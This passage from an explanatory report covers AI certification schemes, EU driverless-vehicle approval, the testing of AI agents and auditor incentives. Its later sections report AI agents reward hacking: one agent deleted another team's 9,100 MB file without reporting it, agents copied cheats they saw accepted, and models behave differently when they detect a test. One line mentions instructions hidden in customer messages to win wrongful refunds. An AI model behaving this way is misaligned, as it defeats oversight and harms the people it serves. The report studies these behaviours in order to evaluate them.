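The published descriptions don't make clear who runs the tests. According to the web page, the scheme includes a technical inspection, but Schweighofer and colleagues write that someone has to investigate a list of common biases and that the scheme evaluates the investigation. The developer may therefore do the testing and the auditors check it. A bank that receives the certificate should ask who tested the scorer, because an auditor's own test on a fresh sample is stronger evidence than a review of the developer's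 results.

The white paper also lists faults that auditors found in real systems. Some developers had trained and tested a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland but planned to sell it across Europe. Others had put images from the same video in both the training data and the test data, which meant the model was tested on much of the same material it was trained on. Some test sets were too small to support firm conclusions. These auditors look specifically for such faults, while a certifier of management systems might happen to notice them in the files it samples.

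### What happens when a certified model changes

TÜV Austria's rule on updates is unusually strict. Schweighofer and colleagues explain that a developer who changes the model without authorisation will generally lose the certificate, because the statistical result applies only to the exact model tested. A new version has to go through the same assessments as the old one.

Each new test gives an inadequate version of a system another chance to pass by luck. Similarly, a provider who runs many tests is likely to get one good result to show customers. The white paper proposes two ways to keep the overall risk of a lucky pass at 5%.

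In fixed-sequence testing, the developer submits versions in order and tests each at the 5% level. This is simple, but the sequence ends as soon as one version fails, so a single bad version blocks all the later ones. The fallback procedure instead divides the 5% between the versions in advance. Suppose the developer assigns three versions half, a quarter and a quarter of the total. The first version has to pass at the 2.5% level. If it does, its 2.5% is added to the second version's 1.25%, so the second has to pass at 3.75%. If the first version fails, its share is lost and the second has to pass at the much stricter level of 1.25%.

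Either method would suit a scoring system that its maker retrains a few times a year better than one that changes every night. Schweighofer and colleagues describe this part of their work as ongoing research, so a bank should not assume that auditors already apply it to every update.

### The scheme's record and independence

When the white paper came out in September 2025, TRUSTED AI was not accredited. Its certificate stated that a system met TÜV Austria's own requirements. The white paper predicted that accredited schemes of this technical kind would appear before the AI Act's assessments became compulsory.

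It is also hard to tell how many systems have passed. In the press release *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (APA-OTS, 2026), TRUSTIFAI refers to "numerous projects" (in German) but gives no total. Another release, *TRUSTIFAI und TÜV AUSTRIA schließen erfolgreiche KI-Inspektion für Global Hydro ab* (APA-OTS, 2026), names one system that completed an inspection. The system detects wear from sediment in hydroelectric turbines. The inspection may be sound and useful, but it provides little evidence about how the scheme handles bias against people.

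TRUSTIFAI advertises the whole process, from a first review and gap analysis to certification by TÜV Austria. This is convenient for developers, but it means a company part-owned by the certifier helps customers prepare for the certificate. A buyer could reasonably ask how the two companies keep advice separate from certification decisions, especially if no accreditation body checks the arrangement.

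### IEEE, Singapore and India

CertifAIEd is a programme from IEEE, the international engineers' association. Agarwal and Nene describe it in one place as a certification for people who manage AI systems and in another as an independent evaluation of the systems against ethical criteria. If a seller mentions CertifAIEd, the bank should check whether the certificate is for a person or a system, and ask for the assessment report.

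Singapore's AI Verify is a testing framework, not a certificate. A company answers questions about its procedures and can use the accompanying software to test its own model, including for differences between groups. The framework has no pass mark, so readers of the company's report have to judge whether the measured results are good enough. In 2025, the AI Verify Foundation also ran a pilot that paired companies using generative AI with specialist testing firms to learn how to test such applications in practice. Taking part did not mean that an application had passed.

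Of these schemes, India's standard focuses most narrowly on bias. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body, published it in 2023. Agarwal, who works for India's telecommunications department, and Nene describe an assessment in three steps. First, the developer completes a questionnaire about the risk of bias from the data, the model and other components. The second step sets thresholds for unfair bias, which the developer uses as a benchmark for the tests. The third step is testing, which combines a review of procedures, fairness metrics and trials of particular scenarios. The standard includes a template for reporting the results, which should make reports easier to compare.

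It also includes a Fairness Score, which combines several metrics into one number. This is easy for a buyer to use, but it can hide conflicting results. In ISO/IEC's example of the lender with equal approval rates but unequal error rates, a combined score might make a serious problem with error rates look like a moderate problem overall. The lender would also need the separate figures.

The Indian standard covers only supervised learning on data in tables, so it suits a loan scorer but not a system that reads CVs as free text. Agarwal and Nene report that work is under way to extend it to images, text and language models, and that the Indian government is funding a testing tool called Nishpaksh. They say certification under the standard is still evolving. One proposal is to set up voluntary assessment laboratories at universities, which have fewer commercial conflicts of interest than private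 auditors.

### How the schemes compare

In this table, "not stated" means that the published descriptions discussed above leave the point open.

| Scheme | Object | Tests or documents | Who sets the limits | After an update | Systems that have passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer catalogue | An AI application in a stated use | Mainly documents, including test reports; assessors can run their own tests | The developer, with reasons | The developer follows its own plan for checking new data and outputs | Not stated |
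| TRUSTED AI | A supervised-learning system in a defined use | Documents, interviews and a technical inspection; who runs the statistical tests is not stated | No general limit; requirements follow from the system's purpose, the law and its risks | Unauthorised changes generally end the certificate; a new version needs the same assessment | "Numerous projects"; total not stated |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | A system or a person | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
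| AI Verify | A company's own AI system | Both | The company or the reader, as there is no pass mark | The company decides whether to test again | None, as there is no pass mark |
| India's fairness standard | A supervised-learning system that uses data in tables | Both | The developer, with guidance from the standard | Not stated | Not stated; certification is still developing |

### The case for voluntary schemes

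Michael Weberberger, who runs TRUSTIFAI, argues that companies don't have to wait for official standards to get an independent assessment. He has a commercial interest in this view, but the argument is sound, because a bank that wants evidence about a loan-scoring system before the AI Act's requirements apply in December 2027 can't get it from a compulsory assessment.

Voluntary schemes also examine an individual system and its errors, which an ISO/IEC 42001 audit may not do. The emotion-recognition study and the faults that TÜV Austria's auditors found both suggest that this scrutiny is worthwhile, but neither comes from a controlled comparison. The study is a single case in which the researchers assessed their own work, and the faults were reported by the certifier that carried out the audits.

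Schweighofer and colleagues regard it as an illusion that performance tests alone could establish a system's quality, and they recommend combining them with a quality management framework such as ISO/IEC 42001.

### The risk that suppliers choose an easy test

A supplier that can choose its own assessment has an incentive to choose one it will pass. Know Center's *TrustworthyAI Assessment Guideline* (2026) describes a "Trustworthy AI" seal from the research company that employs two of the researchers behind the emotion-recognition study. The seal's principles include fairness and human oversight, but also economic viability and digital humanism, and Know Center presents the seal as a quality management system. TÜV Saarland (2025), another of the TÜV inspection bodies, awards a certificate and seal for a trustworthy AI application after checking such things as documentation, release procedures,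 data quality and data protection. None of these checks compares results for different groups. A buyer going by the names could easily mistake either seal for an equivalent of TRUSTED AI.

A supplier can also make a demanding scheme easier to pass by choosing a lenient limit, even when the statistics are just as careful. The loan scorer with the 9-point gap approves 92% of 2,000 creditworthy men and 83% of 2,000 creditworthy women. It clearly passes if the requirement is to approve at least 80% of the creditworthy people in each group. Even for women, a scorer with a true rate of 80% would do this well less than once in 1,000 tests. The same scorer fails if the requirement is 85% for each group, or a gap of no more than 5 points.

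The supplier can also choose the purpose for which the system is assessed. It might have the scorer assessed only for small loans to existing customers, about whom the bank already knows a great deal, and then advertise the certificate to lenders who want to use the scorer on applicants they know little about.

Nobody has a good count of how often suppliers shop around in this way, because a supplier that fails one assessment can usually keep quiet and try another. In the interviews with New York's audit firms, some firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, which shows that companies suppress unwelcome results even under a compulsory law. Under a voluntary scheme, companies don't even have to explain why they have no results to publish.

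A single compulsory test with fixed limits would stop suppliers from choosing their own assessment, but it would lose the flexibility that Poretschkin and colleagues had good reason to want, because a gap that is harmless in an art installation could be dangerous in a care home. A buyer can keep that flexibility without leaving the choice to the supplier. Before asking for bids, the bank can name the schemes it will accept, the groups to compare and the largest gap it will tolerate, and require every supplier to disclose any assessment its system has failed. A large bank has the bargaining power to insist on this, but a small charity buying the same software probably doesn't, and would have to rely on whatever assessment the supplier had chosen.

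## How are driverless vehicles and AI agents assessed?

A company that wants to sell driverless vehicles in the EU must get approval from a public authority, whereas the supplier of a loan scorer can choose a voluntary assessment that its product is likely to pass. Before approving the vehicle, the authority audits how the company manages safety, examines its argument that the vehicle is safe, and has the vehicle tested on a track and on real roads. The company must then report what goes wrong in use. An AI agent that refunds a bank's customers also acts on its own, but it doesn't normally go through a comparable approval process.

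### How the EU approves a driverless vehicle

In type approval, an authority assesses one type of vehicle, and the manufacturer can then sell vehicles of that type. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the technical rules for driverless vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and for cars that park themselves.

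The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its safety management system, meaning the processes it uses to keep the vehicle safe from design to retirement. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority must withdraw it after discovering major failings that the manufacturer doesn't address immediately. This resembles ISO/IEC 42001 certification, except that each type of vehicle also needs its own approval, which the manufacturer can lose if the certificate lapses.

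The manufacturer next presents a safety case, its argument that the vehicle is safe in its operational design domain. This domain is the set of conditions in which the vehicle is supposed to drive, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, which means no more risk than a vehicle with a human driver in comparable service. This applies both to its driving overall and to each safety-relevant scenario, so an excellent record in daylight can't make up for a poor one with cyclists at night.

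The regulation suggests limiting the overall risk to one death per ten million hours of operation. Manufacturers can use another measure if they can justify it, which gives them some of the freedom that providers have under the AI Act. But they have to convince an authority before they can sell the vehicle, whereas the provider of a CV-screening tool assesses its own compliance.

The authority spot-checks the argument and has faults simulated in individual components to see how the vehicle reacts. It also chooses test conditions, such as speeds and the positions of obstacles, and must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests. Simulation can add to these tests but not replace them, and the manufacturer must show that its simulated results agree with physical ones.

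Some tests have firm limits. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian until late, the vehicle must cut its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. When another car cuts in, the vehicle must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is greater than

t = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the difference in speed, β is the braking deceleration (6 m/s² for most vehicles), ρ is the 0.1 seconds the vehicle needs to react, and τ is the 0.3 seconds its brakes need to reach full strength. At a difference of 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, the limit is 1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. For a shuttle with standing passengers, who would fall if it braked hard, the limit is 3.63 seconds. The rule applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

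Regulators can set such limits because braking follows physical laws that are the same in Portugal and Finland. No similar law determines how large a hiring gap between women and men is acceptable.

The regulation contains one rule on equal treatment. If the vehicle can't avoid endangering somebody's life, it must not weigh people by their personal characteristics. Detecting everyone equally well is a separate matter, which a tester would have to check by comparing detection rates for groups such as adults and children, or people with lighter and darker skin.

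People have only a small part in keeping these vehicles safe. A remote operator may tell the vehicle to stop, or confirm a manoeuvre it proposes while stationary, but may not drive it. When the vehicle reaches the edge of its domain or suffers a serious failure, it must stop by itself in the safest possible place. The manufacturer therefore can't rely on somebody noticing a mistake in time, and the experiments on human oversight suggest that people often wouldn't.

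### Reports and limits after approval

Once vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must notify the authorities of serious collisions without delay. It has a month to report certain other events, such as driving outside the approved domain or failing to stop safely when necessary. Each year it must also show that the vehicles perform consistently with the pre-sale assessment. The vehicle records collisions, emergency manoeuvres and failures along with the software version, so investigators can tell whether an update introduced a fault.

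*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes such monitoring as a way to continue the assessment after over-the-air updates. It should give an early warning if the vehicle starts to respond differently from the system that passed. ISO/IEC 42001 also calls for monitoring, but doesn't require companies to send an authority a yearly comparison with their original test results.

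The scheme the EU has used for driverless vehicles also limits how many people a mistake can affect, because it allows no more than 1,500 registrations of each type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for lifting this limit, starting with cars that park themselves. These cars may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in their path.

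For self-parking cars, the approval authority sets the criteria for passing, but the manufacturer specifies the smallest road user that the system can detect. Testers place an object of that size on ramps, behind curves and in parking spaces. If the manufacturer specified a standing child, a car could pass these tests without showing that it would stop for a crawling one. The authority can ask for more tests to check this.

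### The UN rules and UL 4600

The United Nations' vehicle forum approved similar rules for a much larger market on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals and a Global Technical Regulation that countries with different systems can adapt to their own law.

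The first text, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that it was expected to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. A manufacturer that advertises approval under it in December 2026 would therefore be doing so before the regulation is in force.

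Both texts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in use than on tests with a fixed pass mark, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley found that the draft Global Technical Regulation contains general requirements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no quantitative ones. The vehicle must at least match a competent human driver.

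The drawback of this flexibility is that somebody has to decide what competent driving is. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment* describes studies in which expert assessors sit with human drivers and rate how well they drive. This is a reasonable way to produce a benchmark, but two authorities that use different assessors could reach different conclusions about the same vehicle.

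UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, depends even more on the safety case. According to UL, the standard lists the topics that a safety case must address, including risk analysis, testing, data integrity and changes over the product's life. It sets no criteria for passing a safety test and no acceptable level of risk. The third edition added driverless lorries (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023).

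UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* quotes the scope of UL 4600, which describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. A manufacturer that meets UL 4600 has considered the listed hazards and written down why it believes it has dealt with them. A reader still has to judge whether the argument is right, and may need an engineer's help.

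### Self-certification and permits in the United States

American carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet the federal safety standards, and don't need federal approval before selling them. Most providers of high-risk AI will similarly declare their own compliance with the EU AI Act. But federal law requires American vehicle standards to be specific and objective, so a manufacturer that certifies its brakes has a defined test to pass, while the provider of a CV tool has to decide what "appropriate" accuracy means.

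These standards concern the vehicle more than its driving. In March 2026, Sidley found that the United States had no federal regulation for automated driving systems comparable to the EU's. A car could therefore meet every standard for its brakes and lights even if nobody had certified how its software behaves at a junction. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules, though regulators and companies may still use it as a benchmark. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would give the federal regulator more authority and aims to replace the current mix of state rules.

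Federal oversight of driverless cars depends heavily on what happens after they are on the road. The regulator's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes promptly. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that this pushes operators to keep good logs and investigate quickly. Because a crash is reported only after it happens, the report can't protect the people involved in it.

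States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to operate without a driver, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers.

### How many miles would be enough

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far a driverless car would have to drive before its crash record could show that it is safe.

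Their calculation is an exact version of the rule of three. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their own rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. More common events need much less driving:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed | Events expected from human drivers in 270 million miles |
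|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 3 |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 208 |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 513 |

Even 275 million miles of driving would show only that driverless cars are probably no worse than human drivers. To estimate a death rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, and at that rate they would be involved in about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale, and that developers needed other methods too.

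The EU's suggested limit of one death per ten million hours leads to the same difficulty. To show a rate below that, vehicles would have to operate for about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles running ten hours a day would take five and a half years. The cap on registrations protects the public from an unsafe design, but it also slows the collection of evidence needed to show the design is safe. Until that evidence exists, an authority has to rely mainly on the safety case and the scenario tests.

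When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously. A study they cite found that this was too few miles to compare the fleet's injury or death rates with those of human drivers. Suppose instead that a company's driverless cars have driven 270 million miles, with 82% fewer injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about 208 injuries, and the fleet would have had about 37. Allowing for chance, the true reduction would lie between about 75% and 87%. This would be strong evidence about injuries because the gap would be too large to be due to luck, but the fleet might have driven on easier roads or in better weather than the people in the comparison.

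The same miles would provide much weaker evidence about deaths. Human drivers would have had about three, so an equally safe fleet would have roughly a 5% chance of having none. A single death would raise the upper 95% bound to about 1.8 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, but the software changes over so many miles, so the safety of last year's version is only indirect evidence about the current one.

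### A good average and a specific failure

A fleet with such a good record can still fail repeatedly at one task. Suppose its cars encounter a road closed for construction once every 50,000 miles, wrongly enter one in ten of these roads, and injure someone in one of every 100 wrongful entries. Over 270 million miles, they would encounter 5,400 closures, wrongly enter 540, and injure about five people. Those five would already be counted among the fleet's 37 injuries, so its injury rate would still be 82% lower than that of human drivers.

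An injury rate also leaves out failures in which only luck prevents an injury, such as when a car drives among road workers and misses them. Because the cars share software, a mistake one car makes is likely to recur wherever the same conditions do. Human drivers sometimes ignore traffic cones too, but a single update could make every car that receives it start doing so.

If the closures were on freeways, a state might bar the fleet from freeways. The company could fairly object that a ban may lead to more deaths, since some passengers would travel instead with human drivers, who injure people more often. This would be a strong argument against banning the cars from every road. It is weaker against a freeway ban, because an injury rate averaged over all roads doesn't show how the cars perform on freeways, where mistakes happen at higher speeds. A freeway ban would remove only the part of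 the operating domain where the cars had failed, and passengers could still use them on other roads.

The EU's requirement to show safety in each scenario is meant to address this kind of problem. The EU's road tests include temporary roadworks marked by signs and cones, and stop signals from police officers, if the vehicle may encounter them. A vehicle that always ignored cones should fail, but one that misread only an unusual arrangement of cones might pass, because testers can set up only a few arrangements. Failures that the tests miss then have to be found through reports from the road.

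### Certificates and government work on AI agents

Schemes for AI agents are much newer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, launched a standard for agents called AIUC-1 in 2025. The company also works on insurance for agents. It has good reason to test an agent strictly if it has to pay for the agent's mistakes, but it also needs customers for its certificate, which gives it a reason to keep the certificate attainable. A bank that is shown an AIUC-1 certificate should therefore ask for the test report behind it, including the version tested, the number of attempts and the failure rate that would have led to a refusal.

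Governments have so far concentrated on issuing guidance for AI agents and preparing standards. Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an initiative on agent standards the following month. Neither was set up to approve individual agents. A supplier that says it follows one of them is describing its own practice, like a carmaker that says it follows the UN rules but has never applied for approval.

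UL 4600 doesn't cover AI agents, because it applies to autonomous products that move, such as cars and mining machines. A bank could still ask an agent's supplier for a safety case in the same form, with claims, evidence and a list of hazards.

### What carries over from vehicles to agents

Suppose the bank is considering an agent that handles disputed card payments. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the transaction, and can refund up to €200 without asking anyone. An audit of how the supplier tests, updates and monitors this agent would be much like an audit of a carmaker's safety management, and its result would have the same limits.

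The operating domain is harder to transfer from cars to AI agents. A car can measure rain and check its position on a map, but a customer's message can contain anything, including text designed to make the agent wrongly approve a refund. The agent may not detect that a case is unusual. However, the bank can define precisely what the agent may do. It can restrict the agent to one tool, one type of account and €200 per customer per month, and have ordinary software enforce those limits regardless of the agent's output.

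In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to think about such limits. They interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including banking, defence and aviation about how their organisations come to trust generative AI in software. One architect of driver-assistance systems aimed for no more than one failure in 100 million hours. A consultant on underwater vehicles said a customer's wish for one-button autonomy had to be broken into 250 parts that engineers could test. In one government ministry, 94% of staff used generative AI daily while the policies for it were still being written.

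Bosch and colleagues suggest that trust depends on whether an agent's authority matches what the organisation can support through measures such as testing, containment and human oversight. Too much authority creates risk, while too little causes needless delay. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test, and 18 interviews can't show that organisations with a better match have fewer failures. The hypothesis is consistent with practice for vehicles, though, where a manufacturer with evidence for one district asks for approval to drive in that district.

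Scenario tests for vehicles partly carry over to AI agents. Testers can give the agent a faulty transaction record, cut its connection halfway through a refund, or hide an instruction in a customer's message. The bank or an independent tester should choose these cases, as an approval authority does for vehicles, because a supplier can train its agent on cases it knows in advance. Agents have an advantage because a supplier can quickly run 30,000 simulated refunds without endangering anybody. It would still make sense to apply the EU's condition for vehicle simulations, by checking that the simulated failure rate matches the rate in a sample of real, supervised cases.

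AI agents have no equivalent of the braking formula, however. A few speeds and distances describe most cut-ins, so a car that passes tests at several values will probably pass at the values in between. But an agent can make opposite decisions on two customer messages that differ by one word, so testing it on 1,000 messages is weaker evidence of how it will handle the next one than testing a car on 1,000 cut-ins.

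Stopping is also less safe for an agent than for a driverless car. A car that pulls over has usually reduced the danger, but an agent that stops after cancelling a customer's card and before ordering a new one leaves the customer without a card. The bank therefore needs to decide, for each step, whether the agent should finish, undo what it has done or hand the case to staff, and then test that it does so.

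The comparison with a human driver is worth copying for AI agents because it requires measuring how well people do the same job. If the bank's staff wrongly refuse 3% of valid disputes, an agent that wrongly refuses 2% may be an improvement. As with vehicles, the bank should make the comparison for each important type of case as well as overall, because an agent could be better than staff on average but much worse with customers who write in a second language.

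The greatest difficulty is that an agent's underlying model may change before the bank has enough evidence about it. Suppose the bank wants to show from live cases that the agent makes a serious error in fewer than 1 in 10,000. It would need about 30,000 cases without a serious error, which would take 75 days at 400 disputes a day. If the supplier replaces the model every 60 days, each version will handle only 24,000 cases. Even if a version made no serious errors, the bank could show only that its serious error rate is below about 1 in 8,000. Combining results from different versions would help only if the bank had reason to think that the versions behave alike.

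Vehicle regulators deal with this problem by giving approved software an identification number and comparing its later performance with the original assessment. The bank could write similar terms into its contract, requiring the supplier to name the model version, give notice before changing it, and keep the old one available while the bank repeats its tests. For the first few weeks after a change, the bank could lower the agent's limit from €200 to €50 and have staff review a sample of its refunds and refusals. A supplier that rents its model from another company may be unable to promise access to the old version, because that company decides when to retire it.

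## Why can a certified organisation still run a biased or unreliable system?

A certified organisation can run a biased or unreliable system without breaking any of its certifier's rules. The certifier judged the organisation and may never have looked at the system. The organisation set its own limits, and the auditors read only a sample of its records. The system, or the way people use it, may have changed since. The organisation also chose and paid the auditor. Fields such as pollution control and medical devices have had these problems for longer, and their experience gives some idea of which remedies work.

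### Two models from one company

A finding about a company applies equally to everything the company makes, so a buyer can't use it to judge which of two products is better, even when they differ greatly. Gray Swan, an AI security firm, launched a public record of safety tests called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It shows that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The tracker is unrelated to certification, and these figures don't imply that either model held a certificate. But an accurate statement about how Google manages its AI development would have given a buyer the same information about both models.

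Google is not unusual in this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs and its Claude Opus 5 in 14.1%.

The test gives AI agents ordinary tasks and counts the runs in which an agent exploits the scoring instead of doing the job properly, which researchers call reward hacking. The agent might tamper with the scorer, reach the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or cross a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. A model's published figure is its average over the scenarios.

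The figures are imprecise because there are only 25 scenarios. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so small differences in the ranking mean little. But the gap between the two Google models is much too large to be due to chance. Even if every repeat of a scenario gave the same result, leaving only 25 independent results per model, the 95% interval for the gap would be about 33 to 77 percentage points.

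A bank can't assume that its own refund agent would cheat at the published rate, because the agent would have different tools and instructions. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train their models on them, but this makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios are fair. The firm pays for the public tests itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest, and also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Counts of cheating also depend on how well the tester detects it. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to search the records of its own tests for cheating, and treats the rates it finds as lower bounds because the model can miss cases.

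The newer Google model did much better, so Google's procedures may have improved between the two releases. A management audit might reveal such an improvement, but a buyer still using the older model would need the result for that model.

### What the auditors don't see

A certificate's scope may leave out the system a customer is buying. Suppose a software company gets its fraud detector certified and later buys a firm that makes loan scorers. The certificate remains accurate, but it doesn't cover the loan scorers. A company may choose a narrow scope innocently, to learn how certification works on one product first, but it also has an incentive to start with the product that will cause the least trouble.

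Within the scope, the organisation usually sets the limits. The loan scorer with a 9-point gap between women and men could therefore pass an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, while a company with a smaller gap could get a nonconformity for exceeding its own stricter limit.

Auditors check only a sample of records, so they can also miss failures that do break the organisation's rules. Suppose the company has 40 bias reports, three of which show a gap above its limit that nobody acted on. An auditor who reads five reports at random will miss all three about 66% of the time. The auditor could improve the odds by choosing reports on the riskiest systems, but would need to know which systems those are.

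An organisation that knows the date of an audit can also prepare for it. A bank, for example, might put its most careful reviewers on duty that day. With AI, the system itself may behave differently under examination. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) warn in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that advanced models are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. A system could then perform better in tests than in use, even if the tester and the developer were both honest.

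### Changes after the assessment

Retraining a model can make earlier evidence about it out of date, but an unchanged model can also behave differently in new surroundings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six advanced models. The agents worked on tasks with an automatic check, and some could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

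Catching a cheat did little to prevent more cheating. After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents still cheated. The habit also carried over to new problems. When given a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

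Suppose a bank tests a single refund agent and finds that it almost never issues a refund just to close a case. The bank then runs 50 copies that share notes on resolved disputes. Nobody has retrained the model, so the supplier may see no reason to notify the certifier. The original test still accurately records how one agent behaved, but it is weak evidence of how 50 agents will behave when they share notes. Vaid's experiments used tasks designed to allow cheating, so the bank shouldn't expect the same percentages, but it does need to test the agents together.

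### When the client pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which factories with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit by an auditor they hired and paid themselves. The rules included strong safeguards. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

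The safeguards did not produce honest reports. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit. Some 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. When independent engineers measured the same pollutant at the same factories, 59% of the readings were above the limit and only 19% fell in that range. The average price of an audit, about 24,000 rupees, was well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples, which suggests that auditors often hadn't taken them all.

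Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the audit system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

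Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as within the limit. The reform reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the results held when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two. The reform therefore seems to have changed how auditors behaved, not merely attracted more honest ones.

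A survey about six months after the last audits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the other group, mainly because the dirtiest factories had cut their emissions. The factories had reason to worry about an honest report, since the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the study. A truthful audit of a hiring tool in New York would give an employer less reason to act because the city's enforcement record is weak.

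The experiment tested all four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed, although other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Random assignment might do little without the repeat measurements, because a factory could still bribe its assigned auditor. The reform also didn't end false reporting. At factories under the reform, 39% of the auditors' readings for smoke particles fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

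Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. Certifiers of AI management systems may be more honest than Gujarat's auditors were, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on them. But their clients also choose and pay them, and the Gujarat experiment shows that formal rules on competence and rotation may not be enough to offset this conflict of interest.

The researchers could detect false reports only because the law set a numerical limit and a second team could repeat the measurement. A second assessor can repeat a bias test if the first one kept the data and the software version, but has nothing to repeat if the certifier never made a measurement. Changing how auditors are paid also wouldn't make a company's own limits stricter.

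### The PIP breast implants

A company can have a certified quality system and still commit fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone that did not meet the quality standards for such devices. The certifier TÜV Rheinland, PIP's notified body, had assessed its quality system.

According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, each time with notice. It never inspected the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. In 2010, French authorities established that PIP had used industrial silicone. A woman who had received the implants argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed this.

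The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records, but had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. That left a gap, because a company committing fraud tries to hide such evidence from the assessor. The EU's later regulation on medical devices, adopted in 2017, requires notified bodies to carry out an unannounced audit at least once every five years and to test a sample of the products or of the production process.

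Most companies with a biased AI system aren't committing fraud, and many may not know about the bias. The PIP case is still relevant because the assessors relied on what the company chose to show them. Assessors can find honest mistakes as well as fraud by examining product samples that the company didn't choose.

### Whether certified companies do better

Certifying a management system can still have an effect. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of pollution under the Clean Air Act. Facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, reduced their emissions more than the others, even after the study accounted for each facility's earlier emissions and compliance record.

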